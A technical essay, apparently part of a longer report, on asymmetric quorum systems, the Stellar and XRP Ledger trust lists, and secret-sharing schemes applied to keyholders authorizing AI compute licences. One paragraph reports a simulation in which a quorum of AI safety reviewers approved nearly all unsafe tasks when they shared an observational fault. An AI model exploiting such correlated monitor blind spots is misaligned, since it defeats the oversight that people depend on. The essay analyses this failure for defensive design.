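Because there are no lists of suspects, Stellar's quorums also don't distinguish wise participants from naive ones. *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* (2019) says the network works only if, after the malicious participants are deleted, any two quorums still overlap and at least one quorum remains. Participants can't check this when they join, because each starts out knowing only its own slices (*On the Minimal Knowledge Required for Solving Stellar Consensus*, 2023). *Deconstructing Stellar Consensus (Extended Version)* (2019) shows that maximal intact sets, the largest groups able to reach agreement internally, have no members in common. Independent choices of slices could therefore divide the network into groups that each agree among themselves but not with one another.

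In 2019 the choices were quite uniform. *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019) found that the core of the network had twenty nodes, run by six organizations. Every slice had to include five of the organizations, with two nodes from each, or three in one case. This produced 114,688 quorums. The smallest overlap between any two was four nodes, because two quorums could each leave out a different organization and share only one node in each of the other four. To cause contradictory decisions, an attacker would have had to corrupt one node in each of four organizations, which is much easier than corrupting four whole organizations.

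### The XRP Ledger's trusted lists

On the XRP Ledger, each server has a unique node list of validators that it trusts not to collude. It treats a new version of the ledger as settled when 80% of the validators on its list have approved it. The list is flat and every validator on it counts equally, so a server can't specify that two particular validators might collude. It could do so with an asymmetric fail-prone system or nested slices.

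The main question has been how much any two lists must overlap. Ripple's 2014 white paper suggested 20%, and Armknecht and colleagues raised this to 40% in 2015. Then Chase and MacBrough (2018), who worked at Ripple, found in *Analysis of the XRP Ledger Consensus Protocol* that the answer depends on what can go wrong:

| What must not happen | Overlap needed |
|---|---|
| Two servers settle different versions at the same step, if validators tell everyone the same thing | More than 40% |
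| The same, if corrupt validators can tell different servers different things | More than 60% |
| Two servers ever settle contradictory histories | More than 90% |

The figures follow from the case of two servers that each list 100 validators and need 80 approvals. If the lists share 40 validators, the servers can accept different versions, each with approvals from the 60 validators only on its own list and 20 of the shared ones. An overlap of 60 is also unsafe if 20 of the shared validators are corrupt, because those 20 can approve both versions while the other 40 split evenly, and both servers can still reach 80.

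B3 also requires the two servers' lists to share more than 60 validators. The complement of a server's quorum consists of everyone off its list and 20 validators on it. Together, the two servers' complements include everyone who isn't on both lists and up to 40 validators who are. A set that both servers suspect can cover another 20, which brings the total to 60 shared validators.

The last 30 points come from how the protocol recovers from disagreement. A server that hasn't yet settled may switch to a version with more support. To stop it from abandoning a version that another server has already settled, more than half of its list must be honest validators that approved that version. This gives $50+20+20=90$. Chase and MacBrough proposed a different protocol, Cobalt, that would need an overlap of just over 60%.

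Even nearly identical lists don't guarantee liveness. In another of their examples, 102 validators use two lists of 101 that differ in a single name. 51 validators use one list and support one version of the ledger, and the other 51 use the other list and support a different version. Each validator sees a bare majority of its list, 51 out of 101, supporting its own version, so none switches. The network stays stuck until people intervene, even though no validator is faulty.

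*Security Analysis of Ripple Consensus* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and Mićić, 2020) reconstructs the protocol from its source code and shows a safety failure with just seven nodes. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 trust the list 1–5, and nodes 5, 6 and 7 trust the list 3–7, so the lists overlap by 60%. Node 4 is corrupt and sends the first three nodes its approval of one transaction and the last three its approval of a conflicting one. Both groups then see four approvals out of five, which is 80%, and execute different transactions. A B3 check would have flagged these lists beforehand. Node 1 can proceed without nodes 5, 6 and 7, node 7 can proceed without nodes 1, 2 and 3, and both allow for node 4 being corrupt, so these three sets together include all seven nodes, which B3 forbids.

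The same analysis shows that one corrupt node can halt the protocol, even if all the lists are identical, by splitting the honest nodes into two equal groups. Somebody would then have to restart the network manually. The protocol itself causes this problem, since a single common list with one corrupt node easily satisfies Q3 in a large network. Keyholders therefore need a well-designed procedure as well as compatible lists.

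The XRP Ledger's documentation page *Unique Node List (UNL)* now warns that the 90% requirement severely limits how far operators can customize their lists. Servers can instead download a recommended list. According to the notice *Default UNL Migration*, the XRP Ledger Foundation publishes a default list of vetted, independent operators in various countries. Operators don't have to use it, but it is widely recommended as the safest choice. Stellar's community also publishes recommendations. Senn and Cachin observe that these lists solve the coordination problem by making both networks resemble centralized systems with one common trust assumption. If keyholders used a recommended list, its publisher would decide which coalitions everyone should suspect, and the holders who had refused to sign a common list would have the same reasons to refuse this one.

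## What separate suspicions add to a common rule

Holders can declare their separate suspicions and have a mechanical procedure combine them into one set of quorums, so a common rule doesn't have to come from a publisher's recommended list. In *Symmetry all the way down* (July 2026), Amores-Sesar and colleagues prove that for demanding tasks such as consensus, the combined rule survives every failure in which the separate lists would have been useful. Separate lists keep an advantage only for simpler tasks. Telling the two kinds of task apart requires a finer scale than "wise" and "naive".

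### Depth

*Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust*, the 2025 paper in which Amores-Sesar and colleagues introduced depth, defines it one level at a time. Every honest holder has depth 0. For $d\ge 1$,

$$i \text{ has depth } d \iff i \text{ is honest and has a quorum of honest holders, all of depth at least } d-1.$$

A holder's depth usually means the highest $d$ for which this is true. Naive holders have depth 0 and wise holders have at least 1. Members of a guild have infinite depth because the guild contains a quorum for each of them, which makes the condition true for every $d$.

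The 2026 paper has an example with five processes, whose quorums are as follows (12 means processes 1 and 2 together):

| Process | Its quorums |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 1235 |
| 2 | 234, 1235 |
| 3 | 134, 1235 |
| 4 | 2345, 1235 |
| 5 | 2345, 1235 |

Suppose process 5 is corrupt. Both of process 4's quorums include it, so process 4 has depth 0. Process 2 has the honest quorum 234, which gives it depth 1, but it cannot reach depth 2 because that quorum includes process 4. Process 3 has depth 1 for the same reason, with the quorum 134. Process 1 has the quorum 12, whose members both have depth at least 1, so process 1 has depth 2. It cannot reach depth 3 because process 2 only has depth 1.

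In the earlier keyholder example, S gets no further than depth 1 if it suspects only the allied bloc AB and both allies are corrupt. S is then wise, but its only quorum, LSC, includes L and C, which are naive.

### What each task requires

Suppose the court announces a replacement for its personal signing key. Consistent broadcast guarantees only that no two holders accept different replacements. Reliable broadcast also guarantees that if one holder accepts a replacement, they all do. In consensus, holders can make different proposals but must all settle on the same one. By running consensus repeatedly, they can keep a single agreed order of decisions, and *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* describes the problem of agreeing on an order as equivalent to consensus. Order matters if somebody presents an approval signed with the court's old key at about the time the court withdraws that key. Holders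 that process the withdrawal first will reject the approval, while the others will count it.

With separate lists, "all" and "no two" refer only to holders of sufficient depth:

| Task | Lowest depth with a known protocol | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent broadcast | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable broadcast | 3 | 2 |
| Consensus | 10 | 2 |

Each round of messages usually requires another level of depth. In reliable broadcast, a holder of depth 1 will always hear an honest court's announcement from a whole quorum, and then sends "ready". A holder of depth 2 will always hear "ready" from a whole quorum of such holders, and can then accept. The 2025 protocol uses a third level to handle a corrupt announcer that tells only some of the holders.

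An example with six processes shows that depth 1 isn't enough for reliable broadcast. Processes 1 and 2 both have the quorums {3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. Process 3 has only {3, 5, 6}, and process 4 has only {4, 5, 6}. Processes 5 and 6 are corrupt, but 1 and 2 still have depth 1 because both members of {3, 4} are correct. Process 5 makes an announcement. It and process 6 then follow the protocol with processes 2 and 4 but send nothing to anyone else.

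Process 2 hears from 456 exactly what it would hear if everybody were honest and process 3 were merely slow, so it has to accept. Process 3 never hears from 5 or 6 and stays silent. Process 1 hears only from process 4, so it waits forever for something process 2 has already accepted. Process 2 could simply tell it, but process 1's list allows for process 2 being corrupt in every case. (The proof covers protocols in which a process ignores everyone outside its quorums except the announcer.)

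The consensus protocol needs far more depth because it has more steps. In each round, the holders first vote, which leaves them with the same answer or neighbouring ones. They then toss a shared random coin, which has an even chance of bringing them all to the same value. Holders need depth 8 to be sure of finishing the vote and depth 9 to be sure of getting the coin, and the proof assumes that at least one holder has depth 10. The required depth would keep growing if only the holders who finished one round could start the next, so the vote is designed to finish even when some holders take no part, as long as enough honest ones propose the same value.

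It is an open question whether the required depth of 10 can be lowered, but for five keyholders it makes no difference whether the protocol requires depth 10 or a guild. Suppose we start with all the honest holders, then keep only those of depth at least 1, then at least 2, and so on. If a step removes nobody, no later step will either, and everyone left has infinite depth. With one corrupt holder there are four honest ones, and each earlier step removes at least one of them, so no finite depth exceeds 3. A finite depth of 10 would take at least twelve holders, so any smaller group that meets the protocol's requirement already has a guild.

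### Turning separate lists into one rule

The 2025 paper also shows that every execution with a guild has a common list that covers the actual failure. The designer builds this list from the sets of holders that each possible guild leaves out. No honest holder loses by adopting it, because a wise holder's own list already covered the failure and a naive holder replaces a wrong list with a correct one. The earlier protocols that assumed a guild therefore gained nothing from separate lists. Senn and Cachin had already reached a similar conclusion for participants that can only crash. Amores-Sesar and colleagues introduced depth partly to find protocols that would still benefit from separate lists.

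The 2026 paper, by the same four researchers, rules out most of those possibilities. Its conversion starts from any quorum of any holder, replaces each member with one of that member's own quorums, and takes the union of those replacements. Doing this for every starting quorum and every choice of replacements gives the quorums of the common rule.

To prove this, suppose the corrupt holders leave some holder with depth 2. That holder has a quorum $Q$ whose members all have depth at least 1, so each member of $Q$ has an honest quorum of its own. Replacing every member of $Q$ with its honest quorum gives a common quorum with no corrupt holders, so the common rule is live.

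Consistency holds because any two common quorums share an honest member. The conversion built the first from some original quorum, which must overlap $Q$ in at least one holder, $m$, so the first contains one of $m$'s quorums. Likewise, the second contains a quorum of some $n$ in $Q$. Both $m$ and $n$ are wise, so B3 guarantees that these two quorums share an honest member, and that member is in both common quorums.

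In the five-process example, one starting point is process 1's quorum 12. If process 1 contributes 12 and process 2 contributes 234, the union is 1234. If process 2 contributes 1235 instead, the union is 1235. Every other starting point gives 1235 or all five processes. The common rule therefore has two minimal quorums, 1234 and 1235, and it works if process 4 or process 5 is corrupt.

The separate lists also allow for each of the other three processes being corrupt alone, and process 1's list allows for 3, 4 and 5 being corrupt together. No common rule could cover all of these failures, because the sets 345, 1 and 2 together include every process, which violates Q3. But none of the extra failures leaves a process with depth 2. When 3, 4 and 5 are corrupt, for instance, process 1 can still use the quorum 12, but both of process 2's quorums include process 3. So process 1 has depth 1, process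 2 has depth 0, and no protocol can guarantee reliable broadcast or consensus.

The conversion loses nothing for these tasks, but it doesn't necessarily produce the best common rule. In this example, it gives processes 1, 2 and 3 a veto each. Amores-Sesar and colleagues point out that requiring any four of the five processes would handle the same failures and more, since that rule survives the corruption of any one process.

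### Compiling the keyholders' suspicions

Applied to the keyholders, the conversion gives the familiar five-holder rule. As before, let L, C, A and B each use the common list, minus any set that includes that holder, and let S suspect L, A and B separately. ABL is a quorum for A, B and L, so replacing each of its members with ABL leaves it unchanged. The same is true of ABC, ALSC and BLSC. The only other quorum on anyone's list is S's ABSC. Replacing its members in the same way gives only coalitions that contain ABC, so it adds no new minimal coalition.

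This seems a better way to reach that rule than asking everyone to sign the common list. The holders' objections to that list were largely objections to accusing themselves, and here they only have to accuse each other. (They may not enjoy that either.)

With a single rule, a dealer can also issue key shares and a chip can check the rule, neither of which is possible with five separate opinions. The holders can use standard consensus protocols too, whereas Amores-Sesar and colleagues found that putting asymmetric quorums into a standard protocol can break it.

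Naive holders gain the most from the compiled rule. A corrupt court could keep S waiting forever under S's own list, but the compiled rule lets S rely on A, B and L.

But a suspicion can also be lost from a compiled rule without anyone having argued against it. Suppose S submits its original list (L and AB), which clashed with the allies' lists. The theorem doesn't apply, because B3 fails, but the procedure still runs and gives the five-holder rule again. S's quorum LSC grows to at least ALSC or BLSC, as it does under Stellar's definition. A secretariat running the procedure should tell S that the rule gives it no protection against AB.

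### What survives at depth one

Amores-Sesar and colleagues prove that no general conversion exists for failures that leave some process with depth 1 but none with depth 2. Their counterexample has three processes, each with a single quorum: {1, 2} for process 1, {2, 3} for process 2 and {3, 1} for process 3. If process 3 is corrupt, process 1 still has an honest quorum and therefore depth 1. The same holds for process 2 if process 1 is corrupt, and for process 3 if process 2 is corrupt. A common rule covering all three cases would have to tolerate the corruption of any one of three processes, but Q3 requires at least four processes for that.

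The keyholders provide another counterexample if S suspects only AB and the others keep their lists. C is then wise when L and S are corrupt, L when S and C are, and S when A and B are. These three pairs together include every keyholder, so no common rule can handle all three.

S's separate list then helps it. Suppose both allies are corrupt and stop responding, and the court announces its replacement key. Under the five-holder rule, S would wait forever because every quorum includes an ally. With its own list, S can accept the new key once L and C have repeated the announcement. L and C can't accept it under their own lists, so S may be the only holder using the new key, but consistent broadcast allows this.

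Although consistent broadcast guarantees little, several existing systems use it to avoid running consensus. It suits notices that only one holder may issue and whose order relative to other holders' notices doesn't matter. Keyholders could therefore use the compiled rule for licences and rule changes, and their own lists for these notices. If S left L off its list, a corrupt L could still get S and A to accept different replacements for L's key.

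### False and secret declarations

The conversion uses the declared lists without checking whether they are honest, so a corrupt holder can exploit it without declaring anything that looks hostile. Suppose the lab announces that it suspects nobody. Its only quorum is then all five holders, so any quorum that includes L expands to all five. This eliminates ABL, ALSC and BLSC and leaves ABC as the only minimal quorum. A, B and C each gain a veto over rule changes, while L and S become dummies. A lab that likes the existing rules might accept losing its own influence, since a single refusal by A, B or C would keep those rules in place. The lists still satisfy B3, so a secretariat that checked only for compatibility would find nothing wrong.

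The simplest defence is to treat the compiled rule as a draft. The secretariat would publish the rule's quorums, blocking coalitions and veto holders, and the parties would ratify or reject it as they would any other rule. They would also need a procedure for revising their lists later, because if each new list automatically produced a new rule, the lab could wait until after ratification to declare that it trusts everyone.

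If holders keep their lists secret, an equivalent common rule still exists, but nobody has the information to construct it. Amores-Sesar and colleagues call this the unknown-quorums setting and leave open whether a similar conversion is possible in it. The broadcast protocols still work, at depths 1 and 3, but the depth-10 consensus protocol doesn't, because its shared coin requires holders to know each other's quorums. The only consensus protocol listed for this setting is Stellar's, which requires infinite depth and messages that eventually arrive promptly. Participants may also not know who all the others are. *On the Minimal Knowledge Required for Solving Stellar Consensus* proves that Stellar can't reach consensus from the limited knowledge its model gives each participant at the start, and proposes a "sink detector" to provide the missing knowledge.

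A menu of compatible lists avoids the problem differently, by letting holders choose a list without revealing which one. In Senn and Cachin's main example, 28 servers cover every combination of four operating systems and seven locations. A server whose list is based on operating systems can tolerate the failure of all seven servers running one system, plus one server from each of the other three systems, for a total of ten. A server whose list is based on locations can tolerate the loss of two whole locations, which contain eight servers. An ordinary threshold would tolerate any nine failures. The menu therefore covers some failures of more than nine servers, but only if they follow the pattern in the server's chosen list.

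### The cost of checking

Writing out the compiled rule can be impractical for a large group, since the number of quorums can grow exponentially with the number of holders. A computer can instead use the original lists to test whether a set of holders $M$ contains a common quorum. It first keeps only the members of $M$ that have a quorum of their own inside $M$, then checks whether any holder has a quorum consisting entirely of the members it kept. For $n$ holders, this takes at most $2n$ checks of the lists.

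Suppose L, S and C have signed, and S suspects only AB. L and C have no quorum inside LSC, so the first step removes them, leaving only S. Nobody has a quorum consisting of S alone, so the three signatures aren't enough. If A signs too, all four signers have a quorum inside ALSC, so the first step removes nobody and the decision is settled.

Stellar's approach makes an important property, that every two quorums share a member, much harder to check. Lachowski (2019), in *Complexity of the quorum intersection property of the Federated Byzantine Agreement System*, proved that deciding whether a Stellar-type network has two quorums with no members in common is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* shows that the problem is NP-complete even for a restricted class of simple networks. Checking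 whether a given set contains a quorum for a particular participant is easy, taking time proportional to the size of the declared slices. With five keyholders the difference hardly matters, because there are only 31 nonempty coalitions and an official could check them all by hand.

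## What happens when the assumed coalitions are wrong

The four-holder and five-holder rules are safe and live against particular lists of suspects. If a list is wrong, a rule built on it can do worse than a simple count of signatures.

### If captures are independent

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of capturing each of the four holders, independently of the others. A captured holder signs whatever the attacker wants and nothing else.

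Under the four-holder rule, the attacker can authorize compute with A and at least one of L and C, which has probability $0.1\times 0.19=0.019$. The only other way is to capture L, S and C but not A, which adds $0.9\times 0.001=0.0009$. The honest holders can authorize with probability $0.9\times 0.99+0.1\times 0.729=0.9639$, and otherwise they are stuck. Similar sums for the two thresholds give:

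| Rule | Captured holders can authorize | Honest holders cannot authorize |
|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of 4 | 0.052 | 0.0037 |
| Four-holder rule | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Any 3 of 4 | 0.0037 | 0.052 |

The attacker is more than five times as likely to succeed under the four-holder rule as under "any 3 of 4". Moving from "any 3 of 4" to the four-holder rule raises the attacker's chance of success (middle column) by 0.0162 and lowers the honest holders' chance of getting stuck (last column) by the same amount. So "any 3 of 4" is best if misuse is worse than a stall, "any 2 of 4" is best if a stall is worse, and all three rules tie if the two are equally bad. (This counts both harms when misuse and a stall both happen.) The four-holder rule, which names coalitions, is therefore never better than both of the others here.

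*Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* applies the same method to computer networks, adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of failures that a protocol survives. Its calculations also assume that failures are independent, although it stresses that real faults cluster. Even without clustering, naming particular members in the quorum rule can improve reliability if some members are more reliable than others. In one of the paper's calculations, for a network of seven servers, three of them more reliable than the rest, requiring every quorum to include at least one of those three raises reliability from 99.98% to 99.994%.

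The same is true of the keyholders. If A's chance of capture is only 2%, the four-holder rule's figures fall to about 0.005 for misuse and 0.015 for a stall, compared with 0.0015 and 0.033 for "any 3 of 4". The "any 3 of 4" rule is then better only if misuse is more than five times as bad as a stall. But relying on the 2% figure requires confidence in a particular ally, which could change with that ally's next election.

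### If two holders fall together

Suppose the attacker always captures L and S together or not at all. No threshold could handle that case. If L and S are captured and A and C stay honest, only the four-holder rule stays both safe and live.

The next table keeps each holder's chance of capture at 10% but makes one pair inseparable. In each cell, the first figure is the chance that captured holders can authorize and the second is the chance that honest holders cannot:

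| Rule | L and S fall together | A and L fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of 4 | 10.9% / 1.9% | 10.9% / 1.9% |
| Four-holder rule | 2.8% / 2.8% | 10.0% / 10.0% |
| Any 3 of 4 | 1.9% / 10.9% | 1.9% / 10.9% |

If the designer was right about L and S, the four-holder rule is the best of the three unless misuse is more than nine times as bad as a stall, or the reverse. If the inseparable pair is actually A and L, that rule is never the best, however the designer weighs misuse against stalls. Compared with "any 3 of 4", it makes misuse five times as likely and stalls barely less likely. So with equally reliable holders, naming coalitions helps only if the holders fail together in the way the list assumes.

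A shared weakness can matter far more than the number of signatures. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers, two of whom must approve a task. The quorum approved about 0.4% of unsafe tasks when the reviewers' faults were independent, but 99.6% when they shared a fault in what they observed. Keyholders would leave most licence decisions to software, so they could have the same problem even if no institutions conspired.

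### The five-holder rule outside its list

The five-holder list contains the coalitions LS, SC, A and B. If L, S and C are all compromised, or both allies are, the rule stays safe but stalls, as it does when a whole bloc refuses to sign.

Other unlisted events do more damage. These are the smallest coalitions that can cause each kind of failure:

| Failure | Smallest coalitions |
|---|---|
| Honest holders cannot authorize | AB, AL, AS, AC, BL, BS, BC, LC |
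| Two contradictory rule changes both pass | AB, AL, AC, BL, BC, LSC |
| Corrupt holders authorize alone | ABL, ABC, ALSC, BLSC |

The last row shows that the rule has some margin, because no listed coalition can authorize a licence even with one extra holder's help. The four-holder rule has no such margin, since L and S need only one more accomplice, and A needs only L or C.

Rule changes have much less protection. If A and L are both corrupt, they can pass one change with B and a contradictory one with S and C. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that corrupt holders could pass contradictory changes is about 4.5%, compared with 0.9% if any four of the five must sign. Requiring four signatures would raise the chance of a stall only from 6.7% to 8.1%. A designer with no real evidence about who might collude should probably use the four-of-five threshold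 for rule changes.

### Holders with interests of their own

A more basic objection is that real institutions are neither honest nor corrupt in the sense these models require. A government may follow the agreement only as long as that suits it. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) studies holders who all want to learn a secret but would prefer that as few others as possible learn it.

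Suppose reconstruction takes $m$ shares, and all holders broadcast at the same moment. If exactly $m-1$ others reveal their shares, a holder who keeps quiet learns the secret and those others don't. In every other case, keeping quiet leaves the holder no worse off. Rational holders therefore reveal nothing. Adding rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which is the last, because nobody has a reason to reveal anything in that round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

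Halpern and Teague's solution is to make the holders unsure which round counts. For three holders who must all take part, it works like this:

1. Each holder secretly tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$.
2. They exchange messages that reveal only whether the number of heads is odd.
3. If it is odd, everyone with heads broadcasts a share. This means either one holder or all three.
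4. If all three broadcast, everybody learns the secret. Otherwise the issuer deals new shares and they start again.

A holder with heads who withholds its share gains only if the other two also have heads. If they both have tails, they notice that the expected share is missing and stop for good. With $\alpha=0.2$, cheating succeeds with probability $0.04/(0.04+0.64)$, or one in seventeen. A smaller $\alpha$ deters greedier holders but increases the expected number of steps, $5/\alpha^3$, which is 625 at $\alpha=0.2$.

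The guarantee that no holder gains by deviating alone depends on an honest issuer who stays available, simultaneous broadcasts, and messages that always arrive within one round. Halpern and Teague also claimed that no protocol could work for two holders, which would have ruled out pairs such as A and L, but Gordon and Katz found one in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (2006) by allowing types of protocol that the earlier proof had excluded. Asharov and Lindell, in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, point out that the protocols proposed up to then relied on knowing how much each party valued each outcome, or at least a bound on this, which governments are unlikely to disclose truthfully.

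A few reliable participants can make things much easier. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) presents a protocol that needs only two rounds if a small minority of participants is honest and the rest are rational.

### Why licences are different

This problem could arise in Forethought's proposed AGI project, where two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to decrypt the model weights. A founder might well want to be the only one with the weights. The problem doesn't arise with a licence, because nobody gains by being the only one to see a signature.

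Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, make this distinction and propose another model for joint authorization. If the project goes ahead, holder $i$ gets a benefit $N_i$ whether or not it signed, but each signer bears a burden $c$ in time or responsibility. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no holder would gain by changing only its own choice. They prove that there are only two kinds, apart from cases where a holder does equally well whether or not it signs. In one, a minimal authorized coalition signs, and every member's benefit exceeds its burden. In the other, nobody signs, which is an equilibrium unless some holder can authorize the project alone and would gain by doing so.

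Under the four-holder rule, AL, AC and LSC could therefore each be stable, but so could an outcome in which nobody signs because everyone is waiting for someone else. For example, L and C might both want the project, but each hope that the other will join A in signing. A more serious problem is that the court (C) probably gains nothing from a lab's training run. If signing would leave C worse off, AC and LSC drop out and only AL is left. Although the rule gives no holder a veto, A and L would then each have one in practice.

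The earlier proof of liveness assumed that C would sign with A if L and S refused. A treaty could make that more likely by requiring the court to rule on every application by a deadline and paying for the staff to do it. Rewarding the court for approvals would be a mistake because, as Desmedt and Slinko observe, holders may refuse because they expect the project to do harm, and such a refusal can benefit everyone.

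*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes results by Abraham and colleagues that combine self-interest with unpredictable behaviour. The results give conditions under which holders can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages, so that no coalition of up to $k$ gains by deviating and up to $t$ erratic holders can't hurt the rest. Without knowing one another's interests, $n$ holders can do this if $n>3k+3t$. Four or five holders can therefore handle only one deviator, whether self-interested or erratic, and guarding against a self-interested pair takes seven. With cryptography and a reliable directory of public keys, $n>k+t$ is enough for an approximate version. But these limits again depend on how many holders might deviate, not on which ones might do so together.

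### Tracing a holder who sells its share

Another response to self-interest is to make betrayal risky. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) introduced schemes in which a holder who sells its share may leave evidence that a judge can check. The schemes also prevent a dishonest dealer from fabricating evidence against an honest holder. Goyal and colleagues describe tracing as a deterrent that cannot stop every leak.

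In *Traceable Secret Sharing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem later developed a more practical method. They assume the sellers hide their shares in a "reconstruction box", a program that outputs the secret when the buyer supplies the missing shares. Investigators can identify a seller by feeding the box fake shares, without looking at its code.

The earlier example of Shamir's scheme shows how. The secret was 7, the arithmetic was modulo 11, and the third holder had the point at $x=3$ with height 5. Suppose a box contains that point. The investigator enters a fake share at $x=4$ with height 0, and the box draws a line through the two points and outputs 9. With height 1 instead, it outputs 6. If the hidden point is at position $z$, raising the fake share by 1 must change the output by $z/(z-4)$. The change was $-3$, so

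$$z=-3(z-4),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad z=3,$$

and the third holder is the seller. In the real scheme, the dealer draws each holder's position at random from an enormous range, so shares are twice as long as usual.

This method covers only thresholds. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) extends it to any access structure and guarantees that at least one of the sellers is identified, even against unlimited computing power. However, *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) explains that the 2025 model hides the access structure from the holders. They would know the structure if it were written in a treaty.

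The model in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) looks more suitable, because each box is labelled with the holders whose shares it needs. For example, A could sell a box labelled "L". Farràs and Guiot's 2026 scheme allows tracing in this model without unproven cryptographic assumptions, provided none of the sellers appears on the label. They also prove an impossibility result for boxes that retain information from earlier queries.

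Even a perfect tracing scheme would miss some of the most likely betrayals. As Boneh and colleagues note for thresholds, tracing is impossible once the corrupt holders form an authorized coalition, because they can reconstruct the secret and sell that instead. A and L don't need a box, since they can sign together. If A sells its share to L, the buyer is another holder. *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited* (Bormet, Faust and Othman, 2026) shows that existing techniques for a related problem, tracing shared decryption keys, are vulnerable to this kind of insider. A could also keep its share and sell individual contributions to signatures.

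Investigators also face practical obstacles. They have to get hold of the box, and the judge who examines the evidence might belong to the court that holds C's share. Public verification helps honest holders check their shares, but a box that can make the same check can detect an investigator's fake share and give no answer. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) addresses this conflict.

*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues) proposes a deterrent that works without a box. The first person to prove knowledge of the secret gets a reward and everyone else pays a penalty, so each conspirator must fear that another will report first. The simplest version also punishes innocent holders. A fairer version works only for certain rules whose minimal authorized sets all have the same size, which excludes both rules used here. Any such scheme also works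 only if the conspirators fear the penalty. A company might fear losing a deposit, but someone who expects to control the government soon has little reason to fear a fine.

### What no access structure covers

A signature gives chips permission to run, but it can't make anyone run them. Suppose A and C authorize a public service while L and S refuse. Under the four-holder rule, A and C's approval is enough. But if L operates the data centers and S controls the territory they are in, either can cut the power. S, which has the least influence under the rule, may therefore have a complete veto in practice. The only real remedy is data centers in other countries, run by other companies.

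Force is less useful for starting compute than for stopping it. A government that seizes a data center still needs licences once the current ones expire, unless its engineers can disable the circuits that check them. Petrie's thousands of separate blocks are meant to make that difficult, but if the engineers succeed, the government can run the compute without the key holders' approval.

Chips outside the scheme don't check licences. They could be older models, or come from manufacturers whose governments never joined. If there are enough of them for a dangerous training run, a strict rule may just move the run onto them. Tightening the access structure could make this worse by giving labs a stronger reason to buy unrestricted chips.

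The number of holders can also be misleading. If a head of state secretly controls L, S and C, the five-holder rule has only three independent participants, and the head of state needs one ally to authorize compute. A designer who suspects this can add LSC to the list, but can't calculate who really controls an institution. Forethought warns that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It also suggests that leaders may consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity, so a rule that a determined leader could eventually defeat might still prevent the attempt.

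### Mistakes that people can see

The best reply to these objections is that a threshold also depends on assumptions about coalitions, but nobody has to write them down. "Any 3 of 4" is both safe and live only if at most one holder is corrupt. A government that proposes it assumes that L and S won't both be corrupt, though it may never have considered this. An explicit list lets a legislator or journalist ask why LSC is missing, and the designer work out what the system would lose by adding it.

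Suppose an official in Ally Two thinks that Ally One is too close to the lab and wants to add AL to the list. With four holders this is impossible, because AL and SC together include everyone, so the official would have to argue for dropping another suspicion. With five holders, the designer can allow for AL in the licence rule by letting B, S and C authorize together. But AL, SC and B include all five holders, so Q3 fails, and no rule could also prevent contradictory changes. The official can decide whether the suspicion justifies losing protection against contradictory changes, and others can dispute the evidence for it.

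Publishing the list of assumed coalitions works only if the list is candid. Governments may remove the entries that embarrass them and sign the rest. The omissions would at least be on record, and the parties could revisit them after an election or a scandal without guessing what the original designers assumed.
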